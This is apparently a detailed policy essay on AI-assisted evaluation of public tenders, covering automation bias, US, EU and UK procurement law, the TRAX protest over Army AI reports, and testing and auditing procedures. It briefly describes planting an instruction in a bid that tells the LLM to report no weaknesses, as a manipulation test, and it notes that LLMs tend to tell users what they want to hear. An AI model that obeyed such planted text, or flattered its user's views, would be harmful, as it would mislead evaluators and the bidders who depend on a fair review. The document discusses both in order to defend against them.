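Workload gives people another reason to defer, and a better AI can make this worse. If the AI makes 2 errors in 100 bids, a reviewer could check 50 carefully, find only one mistake and feel that most of her effort was wasted. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that organisations may have to spend more to motivate people to oversee an AI as it becomes more reliable. An agency that sets reviewers a daily quota would instead reward them for approving quickly.

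Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing. To approve a suggested "good" on staffing, the evaluator only has to sign. To change it to "marginal", she has to find the evidence on page 143, write a finding and perhaps explain to the chair why she disagreed with the AI. She may also feel safer following the AI than overruling it, in case the bid later causes trouble.

Advice to reject was very influential in the MIT Solve experiment. Okoone reports that the researchers attribute this partly to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. A written explanation also gives screeners a ready-made justification for rejecting an entry. Rejection may feel safer too, because the judges will see any weak project that screeners pass, while screeners are unlikely to hear about a good one they turned down.

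### When the AI is the better judge

Combining an AI's predictions with human ones can make them less accurate, even when the people haven't seen the AI's answers. In the Kickstarter test introduced earlier, people and LLMs separately predicted which technology ventures would raise the most money. Tech Times' *AI Predicts Startup Success Better Than Expert Panels* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the amounts raised, while the human evaluators' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The combined human and AI predictions were less accurate than the AI's alone.

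The table shows how this can happen when a person's prediction is averaged with the AI's. It gives the correlation between the combined prediction and the outcome, assuming that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's and treating these rank correlations as ordinary ones.

| Person's own correlation | AI alone | Equal weights | AI given three times the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
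| 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The best human forecaster would improve the combined prediction, but only if the AI's prediction were given more weight. A weaker forecaster would add almost nothing at any weight. A final human veto gives the human even more influence than equal weights would, because it lets the less accurate judge replace the more accurate one's answer.

This is a serious objection to routine human review, but only where the AI is the better judge. The Kickstarter study could establish that Gemini was better because it had data on how much each venture raised, although most of the people Gemini outperformed were managers recruited online. An agency without outcome data can't tell whether human review is removing errors or adding them.

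### Remedies that researchers have tested

The most promising remedy is for people to think before they see the AI's view. TIME (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had enough time did worse if they used AI early in the task. They remembered less, narrowed their thinking too soon and anchored on the AI's framing. People who worked through the issue themselves before using AI engaged more deeply with opposing views. The *2026 Annual Conference Report* of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) describes a smaller intervention. Renée Richardson Gosline's group asked people to state their own reasons before acting, which changed their behaviour without slowing them down much. That change was not necessarily an improvement, and neither experiment involved rating proposals.

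A separate human rating also helps show which bids need a second look. Suppose the AI is right about 90 of 100 bids and the evaluator, working alone, is right about 80. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on about 26 bids and both be wrong on about 2. If a careful second look settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, about 5 of the 26 will still be wrong, making about 7 errors in total, compared with 10 for the AI alone and 20 for the evaluator alone. However, the second look has to be right more than 69% of the time to beat the AI alone, and the agency still pays for a full human reading of every bid.

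The AI can also argue both sides. In one condition of *Evaluating the False Trust*, people saw arguments for and against the LLM's answer, and this was the only format that helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For bid A, the LLM might argue that an experienced team makes 9 months achievable, and then that the missing lead engineer makes it unlikely, which would give the evaluator something to investigate. But the LLM can't use page 143 in an argument unless it has found it, so this remedy works better against persuasive writing than against omissions.

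Replacing the explanation with a number has had mixed results. People who saw probabilities had the highest recovery rate on one task in the LSAT researchers' study, though this may have been due to chance. They had the lowest overall accuracy on the LSAT itself. Lane and colleagues also warn that GPT-4's percentages in the MIT Solve experiment were not true probabilities.

In an interview with the HBS AI Institute, a researcher proposes an untested remedy, which is to put a few deliberate errors into an AI's output to keep reviewers alert. This would also let an agency measure how many errors its reviewers catch. In a live tender, the agency would have to remove every planted error before the ratings were final, because a company could lose the contract over one that remained.

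A sensible-sounding procedure can also make results worse. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) required some pairs of workers to follow a structured method for using AI together and let other pairs use it as they liked. Pairs who had to follow the method produced documents that scored about 5 points lower. The LLM that graded the documents seemed to favour longer ones, but length explained only about a third of the gap. An agency should therefore test a review procedure before requiring it, even one designed to make people think harder.

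### Reasons for checking and reasons for the record

An agency can't solve the problem by hiding the AI's reasons and showing evaluators only its ratings. It owes losing companies an explanation, and an evaluator who sees only "marginal" has no reasoning to check or to give company A at the debriefing.

Explanations can also expose a bad basis for a decision. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acting as loan officers decided whether to approve real $10,000 loans using an AI's predictions of default. When explanations revealed that the AI had penalised borrowers for being female or non-White, participants were more likely to override it. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions and avoided the explanations. In a second experiment, participants undervalued explanations that would have made their decisions more accurate. Evaluators under pressure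 to finish might likewise avoid information that would create more work.

Those explanations disclosed what had influenced the prediction, but an LLM's written reasons may not. Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's reasons as plausible narratives that fit its recommendation rather than insights into how it reached one. If an agency copies such reasons into its file, the record may look complete without showing why the AI gave the rating or whether anyone agreed with it for their own reasons.

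The need for reasons and the need for independent checking conflict much less if the evaluator writes her reasons first. She records a finding for bid A, with its page and criterion, and gives a provisional rating. Then she opens the LLM's assessment. If it cites a passage that she overlooked, she reads that passage in the bid, changes her rating if necessary and notes why. If it gives a different rating with more eloquent reasons but cites nothing in the bid that she hadn't considered, she should keep hers.

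## Who must answer for the rating in law

An evaluator who records her findings before opening an LLM's assessment also gives the agency a record to show if a losing company challenges the award. No US acquisition rule specifies how far evaluators may use AI, so GAO and the courts apply general rules about who decides and what officials must write down. In September 2026, a court applied those rules to AI-generated evaluations of real bids.

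### What the US rules reserve to officials

Section 15.308 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires the source selection authority to exercise independent judgement, but lets that official use reports and analyses prepared by others. The duty covers the final decision, not the ratings beneath it. For the ratings, the codified rules require the contract file to record the strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks that support the evaluation, but do not specify who must draft those entries. An agency could therefore have an LLM draft every finding on bid A without breaching the wording of 15.308, as long as the official who chose the winner thought for herself. But if she relied on findings that the evaluators had taken from the LLM, she would be exercising independent judgement on material that nobody had checked.

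Subpart 7.5 lists "inherently governmental functions", which agencies may not hand to contractors. They include awarding contracts and voting on a source selection board. A second list covers work that contractors may do but that can come close to being inherently governmental, including the technical evaluation of proposals. Under Part 37, an agency may pay outsiders to evaluate proposals only if qualified government staff are not readily available.

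These provisions are a useful guide to what an LLM may do, although they restrict contracts for services and an agency could argue that it has bought a tool, not an evaluator. A contractor can advise the board on bid A's schedule but can't vote on its rating. If the board averaged an LLM's score with those of its three members, the LLM's score would be close to a vote.

These section numbers all come from the codified regulation, and lawyers writing about AI in bid evaluation still use them. The rewritten version can apply alongside it. *GAO Nixes Protests Over $50B Army 'Marketplace' Solicitation* (Setty, 2026) reports that in October 2026 GAO upheld an Army competition that mixed the two versions. A bidder has to check which version the solicitation adopts for each step before citing a section number in a protest.

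### When the White House rules apply

The White House's Office of Management and Budget sets rules for federal agencies' own use of AI. Under its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, a use is "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests, such as civil rights, safety or access to critical government services. Agencies must test a high-impact system before they use it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal.

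Whether bid evaluation qualifies is debatable. Losing a contract is a material effect, but the listed interests do not clearly include a company's chance of winning one. An agency can also say that its evaluators only consult the tool, which would mean the output is not a principal basis for any decision.

David Timm, a lawyer at Burr & Forman, says in Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) that few civilian agencies report their use of AI in bid evaluation as high-impact. He infers that the agencies either have not adopted the minimum practices or have not disclosed them. They may also have decided that the high-impact label does not apply. In any of these cases, a losing company cannot learn from a public document that an AI read its bid.

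### The White Sands contract at GAO

In May 2025, the US Army asked for proposals to support weapons testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, and it received three. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) describes how the Army evaluated TRAX, which lost, and Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract and won it again.

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
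| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
| Price | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

The source selection authority decided that Southwest Range's technical advantage justified paying $29.4 million more. TRAX protested to GAO, which checks whether the agency's evaluation was reasonable and followed the published criteria, rather than rating the proposals again.

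TRAX first challenged the strengths the Army had credited to the winner, Southwest Range. One was for proposing to keep 100% of the existing workforce, but TRAX pointed to a page of the proposal that gave a figure of 97%. GAO read the surrounding pages and found that 97% was the share of staff the company had retained when its earlier contract began in December 2019. Another page promised to retain the entire workforce this time. An LLM that extracted both figures without their dates could have reported a contradiction that did not exist.

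TRAX also argued that its management structure was leaner because it had proposed fewer hours for its management office. But the Army had praised Southwest Range for short lines of approval, not for a small office. GAO compared the two organisation charts, and they supported the Army's finding. At Southwest Range, every department responsible for the substantive work reported directly to the programme manager, while several of TRAX's reported to a deputy first.

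The evaluators had assigned TRAX a weakness for proposing to reorganise the existing staff by mirroring the missile range's structure. TRAX replied that its proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in another section, and the Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness in error.

GAO nevertheless denied the protest in May 2026 because it found the error harmless. A protester must show competitive prejudice, meaning that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the mistake. The official who chose Southwest Range had listed TRAX's weakness when comparing the bids, but had not mentioned it when explaining why Southwest Range was better. Continuity of operations also counted for much less than management and staffing.

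The counts support that conclusion, since without the weakness TRAX would still have had two strengths on continuity against three significant strengths. But GAO did not discuss whether TRAX would then have been rated higher on that subfactor, or how a higher rating would have weighed against a saving of $29.4 million. Its reasoning also holds only if the official wrote down everything that influenced the choice.

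A losing company can recognise an invented weakness, because it knows what it wrote. But if an LLM left the vacancy out of its summary of bid A, company B would probably never learn of page 143. Its lawyers might see the page if they protested and gained access to the bid under a protective order, but company B would first need some other ground for protesting.

### The AI reports reach the court

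In late July, according to Washington Technology, TRAX filed a complaint at the US Court of Federal Claims, which also hears bid protests. TRAX called the mistaken weakness a "classic AI hallucination" that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* (2026) reports that the Army denied that the source selection authority had used AI but, according to TRAX, refused to say whether the board had. TRAX argued that this distinction mattered little because the authority had simply adopted the board's findings.

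The court bases its review on the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it made its decision. Protesters generally see more of these documents in court than at GAO. Crowell & Moring's *COFC* (2022) describes an earlier case, *Trace Systems*, as a sign that the court was becoming less willing to accept the government's assurance that a record was complete.

The missing documents in TRAX's case came from a platform called FAST TRACK. According to the National Law Review, which gives the fullest account, the Army had told an analyst to test the platform for use in future competitions. The analyst ran it on the three live proposals and produced an evaluation of each. The government argued that these evaluations did not belong in the record, but its description of events proved unreliable.

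| What the government said | What the court learned or found |
|---|---|
| The evaluation board had viewed only one of the three reports | The other two had gone to the contracting officer and two board members |
| The analyst generated the reports after the board had finished | This was probably untrue, because one report overlapped with the board's final evaluation |
| Nobody used the reports in making the decision | Passages about the third bidder were nearly identical to the AI's, sentence for sentence |

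The court ordered the reports into the record for three reasons. First, they concerned the merits of the competing proposals, so they were relevant to the decision. Second, the analyst had probably generated them during the evaluation. Third, the court found that officials had considered them. The whole board had met to view the report on the third bidder, and the other two had gone to the contracting officer and two board members, which the court treated as enough.

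A board can consider a report without relying on it. The Army said that the board had found the output "not useable", but the court held that this had no bearing on whether the board had considered it. The test is sensible because officials cannot reliably say what influenced them, especially given automation bias, whereas an email shows who received a report and when.

Suppose an analyst on the bridge tender tries out an LLM on all twelve bids and emails the results to the contracting officer, who thinks they are useless. Under this ruling, the results would probably belong in the record if company B protested and its allegations concerned them. The agency could have avoided this problem by testing the LLM on bids from a finished competition. The White House test is narrower because it depends on whether the output was a principal basis for the decision. An AI report can therefore be part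 of the court record without counting as a high-impact use of AI.

The ruling does not entitle bidders to every AI-related document or require agencies to keep every AI-generated analysis. If an evaluator pastes a bid into an unapproved chatbot and closes the window, a court may have no record to compare with her findings.

### Why TRAX still lost

The court could compare the AI's text with the Army's because the reports were in the record. The matching passages about the third bidder suggest that someone copied them, since two people reading the same proposal rarely write the same sentences, even if they reach the same conclusions. The overlap was minimal for TRAX and Southwest Range.

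The court rejected the protest because TRAX had not traced any error in the challenged findings to the AI. It also declined to give those findings less deference merely because evaluators might have used AI. According to another National Law Review article, the court held that "more is needed" to establish improper reliance than the similarity it found.

Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network in August, had predicted that agencies would have to prove that a person had meaningfully reviewed the AI's output. The September ruling left the burden of proof on TRAX, and that burden is heavy. TRAX could show that the finding was wrong but not how the error arose, because the mistaken weakness looks much the same whether an LLM invented it or a tired evaluator misremembered where the word "mirroring" appeared.

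The third bidder might have had a better case, at least on copying, because its evaluation contained the matching passages. But it would still have had to show that the copied findings were unreasonable or that the evaluators had broken a rule, and that it had lost a substantial chance of winning the contract as a result. The court decided that copying in one bidder's evaluation did not help another bidder whose evaluation showed little sign of it. It did not hold that copying an AI's assessment is lawful.

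The ruling has limited force as precedent because the Court of Federal Claims is a trial court (not an appellate court, as the second National Law Review article says). Its judges do not have to follow one another's decisions, and the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit could take a different view.

The government's conduct has since become a separate issue. On 5 October 2026, the court ordered it to provide more information about its declarations, the sworn statements it had submitted. Three days later, Lyskawa (2026), in *Gov't Attys Could Face Sanctions Over AI Use Omissions*, reported that a judge of the court had ordered four government attorneys to explain why they should not face sanctions for misrepresenting the Army's use of AI to evaluate proposals. Such an order does not impose a penalty, but it shows that officials who describe their use of AI inaccurately can create a legal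 problem even when the award survives.

### Challenging the explanation instead of the tool

A company that can't prove what an AI did may be able to show that the agency never explained its ratings. In *Eleit Technology v. United States*, decided in January 2026, the same court blocked an order that the Army's aviation and missile command had placed with LogiCore. Perry (2026) explains in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* that the technical evaluation contained too little explanation for a court to review it effectively under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs challenges to agency decisions.

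*Eleit* and GAO's treatment of Southwest Range's strengths together give a practical standard. An adequate explanation lets an outsider find the relevant part of the proposal, connect it to a published criterion, and see why it helps or harms the agency. "Staffing: marginal" fails that standard, while a finding that cites page 143 and the threat to the schedule meets it. The official who makes the award must also explain the comparison between bids, which the Air Force failed to do in the R&K case when it relied on point totals.

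The National Law Review's second article suggests that a protester could win on this ground without proving that AI caused a specific error. PubKGroup expects the first successful protest over LLM evaluation to succeed because of poor documentation. It also warns agencies against filing an LLM's "reasoning" trace, the text that some models print before an answer, as their explanation. Studies have found that these traces do not necessarily relate to the final output.

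Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues that opaque AI tools conflict with the duty to give reasoned decisions. An official can't honestly explain a rating if she doesn't know what produced it. If an LLM rates bid A "marginal" and the official then looks for a weakness to justify the rating, her written explanation doesn't give the actual reason for the decision.

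The usual reply is that officials already depend on work they can't fully inspect. They use contractors' technical advice and software that few of them could reprogram, and 15.308 expressly allows reports by other people. Human judgement is opaque too, since an evaluator's stated reason may not be her real one. Courts test officials' stated reasons against the record, as GAO did with the organisation charts, and do not normally question officials about their private thinking.

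This reply works for an official who has checked the reason herself. If page 143 discloses the vacancy, the finding is sound whether a colleague, a contractor or an LLM pointed her to it. The reply works much less well for a rating she has accepted without checking the reasons. She can question a contractor about how he reached his view, and the agency can ask him for a sworn statement if a company protests. Anyone can also redo a spreadsheet's sums. But an LLM asked why it rated bid A "marginal" will write a new answer, which may have little to do with how it produced the rating. Tillipman's argument is therefore strongest against unexplained scores and weakest against AI that finds passages for people to judge.

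### What bidders can find out

Washington Technology reports that the Defense Department has told bidders in several recent solicitations that it uses AI to help with evaluation. Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, told Federal News Network that he expects contractors to press for such notices and agencies to reveal "a little bit, but not a lot". He thinks the notices will probably have little effect on what companies propose, but he sees using AI to check compliance as different from using it to evaluate proposals.

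Bidders would learn more from a notice specifying the AI's task and the check on it than from a notice that "AI may assist evaluators." The vaguer wording would cover both the safest and the riskiest uses described in earlier sections. The agency could state, for instance, that software will look for missing certificates and the contracting officer will open every file it flags. Chvotkin likewise wants agencies to say what steps people have taken to validate the AI's recommendations.

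After the award, a losing company can use the debriefing to ask whether anyone generated AI reports on its proposal, when, and who received them. The National Law Review recommends these questions because the *TRAX* ruling depended on the answers. Without those facts, a company that suspects AI use is in a weak position. Salient CRGT alleged that part of the Defense Department had evaluated bids with AI instead of employees, and GAO dismissed the allegation as abandoned in January 2026. GAO generally considers an argument abandoned when the protester does not answer the agency's response to it, so the dismissal did not decide whether replacing evaluators with AI would be lawful.

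### Procurement law in the EU and the UK

The EU's main procurement directive, from 2014, places its duties on the contracting authority as an institution and does not require a named official to exercise independent judgement. The authority must treat bidders equally, apply criteria that do not give it unrestricted freedom of choice, and keep a report of its decisions. On request, it must also tell a losing bidder why it was rejected and, if its bid was admissible, what relative advantages the winning bid had.

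In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), the EU Court of Justice held that an authority need not publish its method of evaluation in advance but cannot, in principle, settle that method after opening the bids. An evaluation committee keeps some leeway in organising its work, which might cover using an LLM to sort passages by criterion. Bringing one in to score the bids halfway through the evaluation would be much harder to defend, because nobody could rule out that the authority had seen which bidder the LLM favoured before deciding to use it.

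The EU's AI Act imposes heavier duties on a list of "high-risk" uses, including systems that decide who gets public benefits or a job interview. Evaluating companies' tenders is not on the list.

The UK's Procurement Act 2023 makes unexplained scores difficult to defend. Before publishing the award notice, an authority must send each company whose tender it assessed a summary covering that tender and, if different, the winning one. Under the 2024 regulations, the summary must give the score for each criterion and explain it by referring to relevant information in the tender. The authority must also keep records sufficient to explain its material decisions.

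If the bridge tender took place in the UK and bid A won, company B would read why the authority had scored bid A's staffing highly. If the authority praised the team in general terms and named nobody, company B might ask about the lead engineer. The explanation might not reveal the vacancy, but company B would have more information than a US bidder, whose debriefing mainly covers its own weaknesses.

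### Research funders' rules for reviewers

Research funders have much more explicit rules about AI, most of them for outside reviewers. In 2023, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) prohibited peer reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques. The ban covered proposals for research contracts as well as grants, so it applied to some work that procurement rules also govern. The NIH's main concern was confidentiality, because a reviewer who pastes an application into an online chatbot discloses it to the company that runs the chatbot.

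Later that year, the US National Science Foundation told reviewers not to upload proposals or review information to AI tools that it had not approved. This does not rule out a secure system that the Foundation controls. UK Research and Innovation, which oversees the UK's research councils, went further in 2024 and told assessors not to use generative AI in their assessments.

A secure offline model like the one Thelwall and colleagues used would largely solve the confidentiality problem, but a reviewer who signed its critique without reading the application would still have failed to give the funder her own judgement, which was her job. The rules for reviewers also do not settle what a funder may do with its own tools. Applicants whom the "la Caixa" Foundation screened out with the help of its own classifiers could not appeal, whereas a company rejected in the same way from a US federal competition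 could have filed a protest.

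## Dividing the work and testing the division

A research funder can simply ban its reviewers from using AI, but an agency that wants to use it has to decide which tasks to hand over. It can ask five questions about each one:

1. Can someone check the answer in the bid? If so, an AI can answer first and the evaluator can open the page.
2. Does the answer depend on facts outside the bid? An AI can search public records and suggest whom to ask, but someone has to obtain the rest of the evidence.
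3. What would an error cost, and could the agency undo it? If an error would be serious or hard to reverse, a person should confirm the answer before anyone acts on it.
4. Does the answer involve a value choice, such as how much to pay for a lower risk of delay? Officials should make that choice, preferably before they open the bids.
5. Must someone give reasons for the answer? If so, that person should form the judgement herself.

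The strictest answer should determine who does the task. If parts of a task get different answers, it is usually better to split the task. For example, an AI can compare a bid's arrival time with the deadline, while the contracting officer decides whether to accept a bid that came four minutes late.

Roe and Turnipseed (2026), in *Keeping Humans in Command*, propose a similar set of questions for US agencies. Two are useful additions: whether the tool is working on a kind of purchase nobody has tested it on, and whether bidders could manipulate it. They also ask whether using AI makes a protest more likely, but this is a poor guide to risk because Company B can't protest about an overlooked vacancy if it never learns that the AI missed it.

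Their answers place each use of AI in one of four tiers, from prohibiting automation to allowing it with minimal oversight. Source selection judgements require human approval, but AI may draft the evaluation first. The fifth question leads to a stricter rule, because an evaluator who approves a draft may not have formed the judgement she has to explain.

### The bridge tender, task by task

In the table, "AI" includes ordinary software where a fixed rule is enough.

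| Task | AI's part | Person's part | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Record arrival times | Decide whether to accept a late bid | Compare with the server's records |
| Compliance check | Find each required item and its page; flag gaps and doubtful cases | Decide whether a gap is material and whether to reject the bid | Open every flag; look up the same item in all 12 bids; sample the passes |
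| Sorting text by criterion | Suggest every criterion a passage affects | Read the whole bid | Look for passages filed under too few criteria |
| Findings | Afterwards, quote passages the evaluator may have missed | Read the bid and write the findings | Open each quoted page |
| Feasibility | Extract tasks and calculate finish dates | Judge the assumptions, with an engineer's help | Compare the extracted tasks with the bid |
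| Credibility and past performance | Search public records; draft questions | Interview staff and call past clients | Apply the same checks to every bidder |
| Ratings | Afterwards, point out ratings that lack findings | Rate each criterion | Trace each rating to findings and pages |
| Consensus | List where evaluators differ | Discuss the differences and agree on ratings | Record each change and its reason |
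| Negotiation | Mark what changed in revised bids | Choose the competitive range and what to discuss | Reread the changed pages |
| Comparison | Tabulate the evaluators' findings; calculate totals | Judge how much the differences matter | Recalculate; follow up blanks in every bid |
| Trade-off decision | None | Choose the winner and explain why | Have a colleague trace each reason to the findings |
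| Debriefing | Assemble documents and check page references | Explain the ratings and answer questions | Have the evaluator explain each rating from the bid |

### The staged approach

The Baroni Center expects agencies to adopt AI in three stages. They would start with administrative support, which includes checking compliance, extracting data, and organising and summarising proposals. Analytical support, such as finding inconsistencies and helping to prepare comparisons, would come next. In the last stage, AI would influence qualitative assessments and the reasoning behind trade-offs.

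An agency that delegates tasks to AI in stages can save time on the easier ones, and train its staff, without first solving the hardest problems of oversight. Summarising doesn't belong in the first stage, however, because a summary that omits page 143 can change bid A's rating.

Using AI to find inconsistencies is safer than using it to write summaries, although the Center puts finding inconsistencies in the second stage. If an AI reports that the 9-month schedule conflicts with the vacancy on page 143, the evaluator can check both pages. If the AI misses the conflict, she is no worse off than without it, provided she has read the bid. An agency should therefore introduce this search before summaries.

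Like the Center, Australia's Department of Finance treats summarising as routine. Under its staff rules, employees need not disclose that they used AI for routine summarising if they review and approve the result, according to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*. That rule may suit meeting notes, but an evaluator can't properly approve a summary of a 200-page bid without reading the bid.

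The Center suggests that agencies move to the next stage as their confidence and governance mature. But a tool's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. A tool that has reliably found missing certificates for a year may still be unable to judge feasibility, so each new task needs its own test.

### Evaluators first, AI second

The experiments on automation bias favour having evaluators rate before they see the AI's view. For the bridge tender, the order could be:

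1. Before publishing the tender, officials decide what the AI will do and how people will check it, and they tell bidders.
2. When the bids arrive, the tool runs the compliance check and the contracting officer opens every flag.
3. Each evaluator reads the bids, records her findings and enters provisional ratings. The system saves a copy that she can't alter.
4. The LLM searches all twelve bids for passages that bear on each criterion. Software then removes the passages that the evaluator has already cited.
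5. The evaluator reads the remaining passages in the bids. If she changes a rating, she records the reason and the earlier rating stays on file.
6. The evaluators meet to agree on their ratings.

The LLM should not see the evaluator's findings in step 4. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* warns that these systems tend to tell users what they want to hear. An LLM that had read the evaluator's praise for company A's team might return fewer passages that count against the team.

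When a passage changes one rating, the evaluator should check the same point in the other bids. Mondaq's *Transparency, Bias And Bid Re-moderation* describes a similar case that a UK court considered in 2026. Three evaluators at the Department for Work and Pensions had agreed to give Involve, a video company, 7 on a technical question, but one still doubted that its product met the requirement. The department reopened every bidder's score on that question, and Involve's fell to 1, below the minimum of 4.

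The court held that reopening the scores was lawful and that reopening them for all the bids supported equal treatment. But it criticised the department's records of the evaluator's concerns and of the decision to reopen. It also found that the evaluator should not have compared Involve's product with an existing service, because the comparison fell outside the published criteria and he had applied it only to Involve. An AI search could lead to both errors in comparison if an evaluator followed up its results for only one bid and used them to apply an unpublished criterion.

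The Georgia Technology Authority's *AI-Powered Vendor Evaluation Lightens the Load in Government Procurement* (2025) describes a pilot in the US state of Georgia that used the opposite order. An LLM matched quotations from each bid to the questions, scored the answers from "No Response" to "Excellent" and wrote justifications. Evaluators could then adjust the scores. The Authority reports that this cut evaluation time by nearly half and achieved over 90% consistency in scoring.

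The consistency figure doesn't show that the scores are accurate, and the Authority lists "empirical validation" among its future improvements. The Authority also claims to predict vendor risk up to 30 to 40% more accurately, but the project lasted only five months, which is too short to see how most large contracts turn out. If the consistency figure includes scores that evaluators adjusted after seeing the AI's, some of the agreement may be deference to the AI. Having evaluators rate every tender before they see the AI's output avoids this problem and lets the agency compare the two fairly.

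Official guidance rarely prescribes an order of work. Buying for Victoria, an Australian state government's procurement guide, makes buyers accountable for their decisions, requires records of AI use, and tells buyers to disclose uses that could significantly affect suppliers. It does not specify whether evaluators should rate bids first, or require trials on past tenders or audits of samples. The UK Government's *PPN 017* covers AI in procurement, but according to the law firm Trowers & Hamlins, it deals mostly with suppliers' use of AI to write bids and gives little guidance on evaluation.

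### What to record

The Baroni Center wants records to show how evaluators used the tool, what it produced, what they accepted or rejected, and how they reached their conclusions. For one search of bid A, the log might contain:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | The model's name, version and settings, and the version of the criteria |
| Prompt | "Quote any sentence about who will lead the work and when they will be available, with page numbers." |
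| Documents supplied | Bid A, technical volume, all 200 pages |
| Output | The full text, including the sentence from page 143 |
| Who saw it, and when | The staffing evaluator at 10:40, after saving her rating at 9:15 |
| What she accepted | The passage on page 143; she rejected two others as irrelevant |
| What changed | Staffing, from "good" to "marginal", because she had missed the vacancy |

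The times show that she rated the bid before she saw the output. The log should also identify who or what drafted each finding. In its lawsuit, TRAX complained that the Army's records did not show whether the winner's strengths came from a person or an AI, according to Washington Technology.

Some agencies plan to keep much less. Burr & Forman describe a US Special Operations Command competition whose terms allow AI to summarise proposals and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Under those terms, the tool's report data "is not saved". If an evaluator relied on a summary that omitted a vacancy, nobody could later find out what she had read.

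More text doesn't necessarily make a record better, though. In *Abdicated Judgment*, Tillipman warns that AI can fill a file with analysis that nobody at the agency can defend. The log supports the evaluator's reasons but can't replace them. Tillipman wants a tool's output to give readable reasons, follow the published criteria, link its conclusions to the proposal, and let evaluators question or reject it.

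The agency also needs the LLM supplier's cooperation, because many LLMs run on the supplier's computers and the supplier can update the model during a tender. Roe and Turnipseed recommend a contract clause that requires notice and government approval before any change that could materially affect the output. Without such a clause, the agency might evaluate bid A with one version of the model and bid B with another.

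### Protecting confidential bids

Bids contain prices, designs and personal details that competitors would like to see. The Baroni Center says that before uploading bids, an agency should ask where the platform stores the data, whether the supplier keeps it or trains models on it, and whether another customer could access it. US agencies should also ask whether the platform is authorised under FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services.

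Georgia ran its tool inside a system the state owned and managed. The design included encryption, access limited by job role, and the removal of vendors' names during evaluation. Removing names may reduce bias, but a bid's contents can still identify the company, and evaluators need the name to check past performance.

Some guidance is stricter. According to Procurement Journey, a guide for Scottish buyers, the Scottish Government advises against using personal or sensitive information in AI tools at all. Taken literally, this would rule out uploading a staffing plan with engineers' names and CVs. Under Victoria's guide, buyers should instead match the information's security marking to what the approved tool can handle, which would allow a secure system to read a complete bid.

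The agency should process each bid in a separate session so that text from bid B can't end up in a finding on bid A. It should also protect the log as carefully as the bids, because the log quotes them.

### Testing before use

The agency should first try the tool on a competition that has already finished, since TRAX's case shows that a trial on live bids can end up in court. It should choose one with full records of the evaluators' findings, and remove any mention of the result from the files. The old bids are still confidential, so they need the same protection as new ones.

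For compliance checks, the agency can count false alarms and misses separately. For the search for omissions, it can measure how many of the evaluators' recorded weaknesses the LLM's passages would have revealed. Someone should also read the extra passages, because some may reveal weaknesses the evaluators missed.

The agency can then change features of an old bid that should not affect the results, such as by adding 20 pages of repetition, moving the staffing section to the end or changing the company's name. It should also run the unchanged bid several times to see how much the results vary without any changes. Suppose the LLM finds 9 to 11 relevant passages in each run of the original but only 6 after the staffing section moves. The agency then knows that the LLM searches the end of a bid poorly, which is where company A might disclose a vacancy.

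Other changes should affect the output. If the agency changes "has appointed" to "expects to appoint" on one page, the LLM should quote that sentence when asked about staffing risks. The agency can also hide an instruction in the bid telling the LLM to report no weaknesses, but the LLM should ignore it. Roe and Turnipseed also recommend testing for manipulation and comparing error rates for different types of company where possible.

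### Auditing samples during use

A tool that passed its tests can still fail on new bids, so the agency should keep checking it. Suppose the compliance tool makes 600 checks on the twelve bids, flags 42 and passes 558. A random sample of 80 from all 600 would include only about six flags, too few to estimate how often the tool raises false alarms. The agency should review all 42 flags and draw a separate sample from the passes. Whoever audits the sample should answer each question before seeing the tool's answer.

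If she checks 80 passes and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be close to 4%. At an error rate of *p*, the chance of *n* clean checks in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 80 checks, that chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.7%. A quick approximation, the "rule of three", is that the rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n* after *n* clean checks.

For the bridge tender, about 20 of the 558 passes could therefore be missed defects even if the sample were clean. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 clean checks. With only twelve bids, the agency would do better to check its five most important requirements by hand in every bid. That takes 60 checks and leaves no sampling uncertainty about those requirements.

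When a sample contains disagreements, the range for the true rate is wider than people tend to expect. MIT Solve's audit of 80 decisions found 10 disagreements, which implies a true rate of roughly 7% to 22% using the Wilson interval, a standard formula. The rate of wrongful rejections alone would be less certain, because they were only part of the sample.

Checking a sample also measures the error rate without correcting the errors outside the sample. In a hypothetical example from Roe and Turnipseed, an AI extracts data from more than 75 companies' replies to a request for information. Staff check about 20% of the data and reach over 95% agreement after one round of adjustments. If 5% of 1,500 extracted facts were wrong, checking 20% of the facts would find about 15 of the 75 errors and miss about 60.

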